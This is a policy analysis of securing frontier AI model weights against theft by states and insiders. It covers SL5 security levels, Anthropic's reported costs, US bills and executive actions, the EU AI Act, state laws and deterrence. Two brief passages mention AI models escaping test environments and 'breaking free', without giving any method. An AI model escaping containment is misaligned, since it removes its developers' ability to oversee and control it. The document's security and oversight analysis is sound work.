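The aim is for US developers to be able to switch SL5 on within three to six months of deciding to. A company would prepare the slowest parts in advance and accept the daily restrictions only once it needed them. Suppose full SL5 would slow research by 25 per cent, and a company needs it only in the last of the next three years. The company would lose the equivalent of nine months of research if it applied SL5 throughout, but only three if it switched it on for the last year, in addition to what the preparations required.

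However, the switch cannot undo an earlier theft. The Task Force thinks that, on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive after AI can automate AI research. If Anthropic's early 2027 date is right and developers are ready for SL5 only in 2028 or 2029, the most sensitive models would have weaker protection for at least a year.

### What security costs the company

Rosen said that better protection would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting employees' access, and that these measures could slow model development. Few figures exist, and most come from Anthropic.

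| Cost | Evidence from Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Staff | About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy in spring 2026; more than 100 other technical staff moving to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards from November |
| Products | Product teams temporarily stopped developing most new features |
| Research | Some researchers left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security |
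| Time | Training of the next frontier model delayed by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027 |

Not all of this was due to security. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Amodei said the delay would give the company time to "improve the security guarding its model weights" and also its work on alignment. The spring transfers were temporary, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer.

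The lasting drawback would be the restrictions on how people work. Researchers who can't open the weights, talk freely to other teams or install software when they need it will try fewer ideas, and some may leave for a company with fewer rules. Anthropic has run real workloads in prototype secure environments to measure the loss of productivity, but its October update gives no result. If it published a percentage, other developers could plan with a measured figure instead of guesses like the 25 per cent above.

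Six weeks can be a large share of a developer's lead. Amodei noted that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Estimates cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imply that effective compute grows 15-fold a year. At that rate, a rival that kept going would increase its effective compute by a factor of about 1.4 in six weeks. Anthropic may lose less ground than this, because it could continue other research in the meantime.

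A company thinking only of its lead might not find such a delay worthwhile. Suppose it is four months ahead and a theft would wipe out that lead. A six-week delay would cut the lead to about 2.6 months. Even if the extra security removed all risk of theft, the delay would increase the expected lead only if the chance of theft had been above roughly 35 per cent. The delay is easier to justify if the new defences also protect later models, and the calculation changes completely if the company counts the harm that a stolen model could do to other people.

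Competition pushes each company to spend less on security than would be best for everyone. If all the leading developers delayed by six weeks, none would lose ground to the others, though they could still lose some to companies abroad. Anthropic wants a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace, and Amodei argues that voluntary commitments won't be enough.

### Whether the top level is attainable

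The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed about whether anything above SL3 was necessary or could work. The table shows what each view, and the SL5 Task Force's intermediate position, would mean for a budget.

| View | What a developer should spend on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 is enough against everyone | Completing SL3 and keeping it up to date | Rosen and Anthropic both judge protection near this level insufficient against advanced states |
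| SL5 is attainable with time and outside help | SL3 now, plus secure buildings, chips and vetting ordered years ahead | Nobody has built a complete SL5 system or tested one |
| Nothing can seriously hinder a top state | SL3, faster detection of thefts and plans to limit the harm; possibly fewer dangerous models | Many state operations are routine ones, which SL4 might stop |

The first view has become harder to defend since 2024. It depends on states having few ways past two good layers of defence, and AI has made it easier to obtain zero-days and to move around inside a network.

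SL4 is useful even if a determined top state would eventually succeed, and people who hold the last view may be right that one would. Most state operations are routine, and delaying a theft until open models catch up protects most of the model's value.

An imperfect defence can still justify its cost. If the theft of a model would do $10 billion of harm to the world, security that lowered the chance of theft from 80 to 60 per cent would prevent $2 billion of expected harm, even though the theft would remain more likely than not.

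In May 2026, after early discussions, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks, a central part of SL5, were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run inference systems in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on comparable physical security, and the prototype doesn't show that thousands of researchers could work this way.

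Other developers can start the same way, by isolating inference for their most sensitive model, before the experts settle their dispute. If SL5 later proves unachievable, the isolation would still make routine operations by state attackers harder.

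## What governments provide and require

A developer could implement every measure in RAND's benchmarks and still lack several things that only a state can provide. The US government has begun to offer some of them on a voluntary basis. Binding security duties come mainly from the European Union, a few US states and defence contracts.

### What a company can't supply itself

| What the developer lacks | Why it can't supply it | What a government could do |
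|---|---|---|
| Classified intelligence on attackers | Much of it comes from intercepted communications and spies | Warn a developer that a foreign service is targeting it |
| Security clearances | A company needs a government sponsor, and only the state can search intelligence files | Sponsor the few people who could copy the weights |
| Certified encryption devices | The NSA controls who may hold the devices it certifies for secret information | Supply them for links between secure sites |
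| Counter-intelligence | A company can't search homes or follow suspects abroad | Investigate recruiters as well as the employee they approached |
| Deterrence | A company can't arrest anyone or impose sanctions, and US law generally forbids it to hack back | Prosecute, impose sanctions or retaliate |

Companies can partly replace some of these. For example, the SL5 draft uses two commercial encryptors in series instead of a certified device, and private vetting covers part of what a security clearance covers. Companies cannot buy a replacement for the other three.

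Intelligence is useful only if the company can act on it. Suppose an agency learns that a foreign service knows of an undisclosed flaw in a firewall the developer uses. The agency can tell the developer's head of security, who has a clearance, but the engineers who run the firewall don't have one. If they replace the firewall overnight, the foreign service may realise that someone has exposed its method. Agencies therefore often remove details before sharing a warning, which can leave the company with little to act on.

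The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) proposes faster security clearances for leading AI companies and researchers, or one-time briefings on a particular secret. The committee had repeatedly heard that nobody was adequately engaging these companies on counter-intelligence. It directed the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to set up briefings and exchanges of information on break-ins, sabotage and attempts to copy models.

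### The bills for an NSA playbook

The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would have the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which works with industry on protecting AI systems, write a government playbook. Four representatives, two from each party, proposed the bill, H.R. 3919, in June 2025.

The bill covers advanced AI that would pose a grave threat to national security if a state or another well-resourced attacker stole it. The NSA's director would decide which systems qualify. The playbook would have to identify:

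- weaknesses in data centres and at AI developers, especially those that ordinary computer systems don't share;
- the models, research insights and other information that would most help a thief;
- ways to detect, prevent and respond to attacks;
- any levels of security that would need substantial government involvement;
- how the government would be involved at those levels.

For the last item, the NSA would have to describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment, including how the project would vet staff, protect model weights and plan for emergencies. The bill would not start such a project, but a published description would let Congress compare its cost with that of helping private companies reach SL5.

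The NSA could put detailed methods and intelligence assessments in a classified annex. It would also have to write general guidelines that companies can use and release a public version of its final report. Congress would get a progress report within 90 days of the bill becoming law and the final report within 270. The NSA would have to interview experts, visit AI facilities and work with a federally funded research centre that has studied how to protect models from states. RAND, which runs several federally funded research centres, fits that description.

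Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a companion bill in November 2025. According to FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill*, it names several partners for the NSA, including the Department of Energy's laboratories and CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards. Under the bill, the NSA would identify parts of the supply chain where an attacker could undermine the integrity or availability of US systems, so the bill covers sabotage more clearly than the House version does.

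Neither playbook would bind a developer. H.R. 3919 places duties only on the NSA's director, and one clause states that identifying security levels that need government involvement does not authorise or require any regulation or enforcement.

### What Congress has passed

H.R. 3919 went to the House Intelligence Committee. AGORA's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the bill as not enacted when the database's staff last collected the text in January 2026. Congress had by then put a similar but weaker instruction into the annual defence act. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) reproduces the provision, which became law on 18 December 2025.

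| | H.R. 3919 | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | "AI Security Playbook" | "Security guidance" |
| Threat | Theft by states and other well-resourced attackers | Theft or sabotage by hostile states |
| Deadline | Final report in 270 days | None |
| Work with developers | Mandatory for the NSA | Optional and voluntary |
| Public version | Required | Not required; the NSA may share the guidance at classified or unclassified levels |
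| Study of a secure government project | Required | Absent |

The NSA therefore has a legal duty to write and publish guidance, but it can meet that duty without producing anything that a developer's uncleared engineers can read. Section 6601 also omits the most important question for SL5, which is where a company's own efforts stop being enough.

In July, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) voted for a bill for the 2027 budget year that would write the AI Security Center's role into law and expand it. The Senate's version would have the center share intelligence with frontier developers in a three-year pilot and open a testbed where private and academic researchers can study AI security.

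Congress usually includes intelligence bills in the defence act, as CyberScoop's *House intel bill includes provisions on state and local threat intelligence* explains. On 17 November 2026, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* called the future of the 2027 defence act uncertain because the parties disagreed over spending and Iran, and control of both chambers was about to change. Bills not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 lapse and must be reintroduced.

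Legal protection for companies that share warnings has also been unreliable. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields them from some lawsuits and competition claims. It expired on 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that Congress revived it in February, but only until the end of September. Uncertainty about whether the protection will last gives companies' lawyers a reason to delay warnings.

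### The executive order and the memorandum of June 2026

President Trump signed two documents in the same week of June 2026. Only the second contains a programme for protecting developers.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. Most of its instructions to agencies concern other matters, such as strengthening government systems, coordinating the discovery and repair of software flaws, and giving priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. No section covers securing a developer's own offices, staff or data centres.

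The order also sets up classified tests of how well models can hack. If a model passes a threshold, the NSA's director can designate it a "covered frontier model". Developers may then choose to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

Such a test measures what a thief could do with a model. It does not assess how hard the model is to steal, so a developer could cooperate fully and still keep the weights on a poorly guarded server. The government could tie stronger protection requirements to the designation, but the order does not. Testing can also give attackers another route to the model, so the order calls for confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk protections while the government has access.

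The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, deals with theft more directly. It gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, help with vetting staff, better physical and digital security at data centres, and research that companies can't do alone. They may also include technical support like that for defence contractors. The NSA already offers those contractors free services, such as blocking connections to known malicious sites.

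This list covers much of what companies lack, but the memorandum says only that the partnerships "may" include each item, creates no right to any of them, and doesn't require agencies to publish the results. It also orders a plan for high-security government computing facilities, which could eventually provide experience with buildings suitable for SL5.

The memorandum also gives the government leverage over companies. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. One policy is that no supplier may be able to disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, including to share threat intelligence. A dispute over how the military uses a model could therefore threaten both a company's sales and the security help it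 gets from the government.

### Security duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act contains the broadest binding duty. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

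The EU AI Act's requirement for "adequate" cybersecurity gives engineers little to build from. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025, adds some detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the legal duty and show how it does so.

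Under the code, a company first sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. This minimum is close to RAND's third class. A company could argue that it need not expect attacks from a leading state, but that would be hard to defend if such a state has obvious reasons to steal its model.

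The code then lists measures that overlap heavily with SL3. They include a register of every place that holds the weights, encryption, restricted interfaces, background checks, and outside security reviews. A signatory may use different measures if they achieve the same objectives. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved.

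The Act mainly covers models on the EU market and exempts some research before release, so it is less clear how far it protects a model that a developer uses only internally to automate its own research, which is the SL5 draft's main use case.

### State law and defence contracts

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a frontier model must publish a safety framework, including how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering. It must also follow that framework, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply by publishing a modest plan and following it.

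SB 53 also has a reporting gap because it counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model, the developer would have no duty to report it under that part of the definition, even though a warning would be most useful in the first weeks after the theft.

A federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would close the gap. Its text dated 22 July counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as an incident, even if no one is harmed. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* says companies would have 72 hours to report an incident. It warns that the definition of loss of control might also cover every model that escapes from a test environment, which could produce many reports of minor events.

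Other states have gone further than California in some respects. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois's S.B. 315 is the first state measure to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

Congress may replace some of these rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares state laws with the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that would create federal requirements for frontier models. Mondaq reports that the draft would block state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress blocked state laws but set weak security requirements, developers could have fewer duties than they do now.

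Governments can also bind companies through defence contracts. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and add it to its procurement rules. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026), the framework will cover source code, model weights and training methods, with the strictest requirements for highly capable systems. The law firm expects these rules to influence the wider market. But they bind only companies that take the contracts, and probably only for the models those companies supply, so they might not cover a developer's strongest internal model.

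### What older compliance regimes suggest

RAND has studied seven compliance regimes for lessons that might apply to AI, including the US regimes for nuclear power, chemicals and health care. These three differ in how precisely they define the threat and how thoroughly they check defences.

| Regime | How it sets requirements | How the government checks | What AI policy could take from it |
|---|---|---|---|
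| Nuclear power | Defines the attacking force that a plant must withstand | Inspections, and mock attacks at least every three years | Test against a stated attacker |
| Chemical plants | Sorted sites into four risk tiers, with performance standards for each | Approved each site's plan and inspected it | Let sites choose their measures, but check the plan |
| Health care | Requires safeguards that are reasonable for the organisation's size and risks | Investigates complaints and breaches; companies must report breaches | Make losses visible, even for small organisations |

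The nuclear approach is closest to RAND's security levels, because it starts with an attacker and tests whether the defence would hold. It also limits what a private operator has to do. Under federal rules, a US nuclear plant doesn't need design features specifically to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government, and the state takes responsibility for that threat.

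AI developers can't rely on the same division of responsibility so easily. The state can see an army approaching a power station and stop it at the border. But a hacker working for a foreign government enters through the company's own network, so the company has to build the defence even if the state helps pay for it.

Congress let the chemical programme's legal authority expire in July 2023, and the government could then no longer require sites to follow their security plans. A secure AI building takes years to complete, and a company will hesitate to order one if the rule that justifies it could lapse in the same way before the work is finished.

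The health care rules give companies the kind of discretion that RAND's fixed levels are meant to limit. Small clinics need that discretion, but a frontier developer could abuse it.

### Why the experts put deterrence first

In the expert ranking Gekker and colleagues published in July 2026, deterrence came first in importance, ahead of confidential computing and the sealed module for weights. Cost-effectiveness was ranked separately, since a cheap improvement can be good value even if it is modest.

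Deterrence can reduce attacks by every route at once. In the earlier example, 20 operations, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, together give attackers an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the threat of punishment persuades them to cancel half, the chance falls to 65 per cent. The developer would have to halve the success rate of every operation to get about the same benefit (64 per cent).

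But for the threat to be credible, the government must identify who was responsible, be willing to reveal enough evidence to justify a response, and have a punishment that outweighs the value of the model. A state that expects advanced AI to decide a military contest may accept sanctions in order to get it. States also routinely spy on one another, so a severe response to one theft could look arbitrary or provoke retaliation. In September 2026, US agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of distillation, but an accusation alone does little harm to the accused.

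The overturned economic espionage convictions in Linwei Ding's case showed the limits of criminal law. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would treat any enterprise based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea as an arm of a foreign government in economic espionage cases. Prosecutors might then need to prove only that a defendant intended to benefit a Chinese company, not the Chinese government. That would make convictions easier to win, but it would also classify some ordinary commercial theft as espionage.

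A developer shouldn't use the ranking to decide what to fund, because the ranking includes deterrence, which a developer can't provide. It can help governments deter attackers by keeping logs that an intruder can't alter and by reporting thefts quickly. Without such evidence, a government may not know whom to punish.

### Compulsion or partnership

The main argument for making security measures compulsory is that the company that does least can contribute most of the risk. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models. Four face a 10 per cent chance of theft, and the fifth, which has joined no partnership, faces 60 per cent. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 74 per cent. If the four careful companies halve their own risk, that overall chance falls only to 67 per cent. If the fifth instead cuts its risk to 10 per cent, the overall chance falls to 41 per cent.

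A voluntary programme tends to attract companies that already take security seriously. A common rule would reach the others and reduce the competitive penalty for spending time on security. Developers abroad could still ignore it, so the benefit is largest if the countries that host leading developers adopt similar rules.

Partnership works better than regulation where nobody yet knows what to require, as with SL5. Companies couldn't comply with a law that required SL5 now, because SL5 needs chips that don't exist. Joint research and trial facilities would produce better evidence about what to require, and a company is more likely to show government engineers its weaknesses if it doesn't expect to be fined for them.

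Secrecy is a problem with either approach. Detailed requirements could help attackers, so some of them have to stay classified. But outside engineers can't correct mistakes in classified requirements, and the public can't tell whether a company has met them. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised its "ad-hoc" strategy. A public standard with a short classified annex, as H.R. 3919 proposed, would be better. Congress's auditors could check the annex on the public's behalf, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that one House draft would already have them audit the protection of model weights.

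State control is a more serious worry, because officials can use security powers for other purposes. An official who can withdraw a researcher's clearance or close an insecure data centre can also threaten to do so when a company refuses a military contract. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the Trump administration already runs a licensing system in practice. It wants mandatory disclosure and access to the courts whenever the government restricts a model, and possibly a power for Congress to overrule the restriction. Those safeguards suit security inspections too, and keeping the inspectors separate from the agencies that buy AI would also help.

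Small companies would suffer most from badly designed rules. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for at least two dozen security staff. At $250,000 each, they would cost $6 million a year, which a large developer could easily afford but which might bankrupt a start-up. California's revenue threshold spares small companies this expense, but a dangerous model is just as useful to a thief if it comes from a small company. It makes more sense to base the duty on what the model can do, and to let small companies share or rent secure facilities.

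Rules can also be slow. Under H.R. 3919, the NSA would have 270 days to finish its playbook. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would almost quadruple in 270 days. A law that listed exact products or encryption methods could soon force companies to keep outdated ones. Legislators can partly avoid this by requiring an outcome and regular tests, and letting a technical agency update the details.

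Governments have good reason to require something close to SL3 for dangerous models, because the experts broadly agree on most of its measures and companies can hire people to test them. Before requiring SL4 or SL5, governments would have to supply the intelligence, clearances and research that companies lack. They can require companies to report suspected theft of weights without waiting for either step, because reporting costs little, works for companies of any size and gives other developers time to check their own systems.
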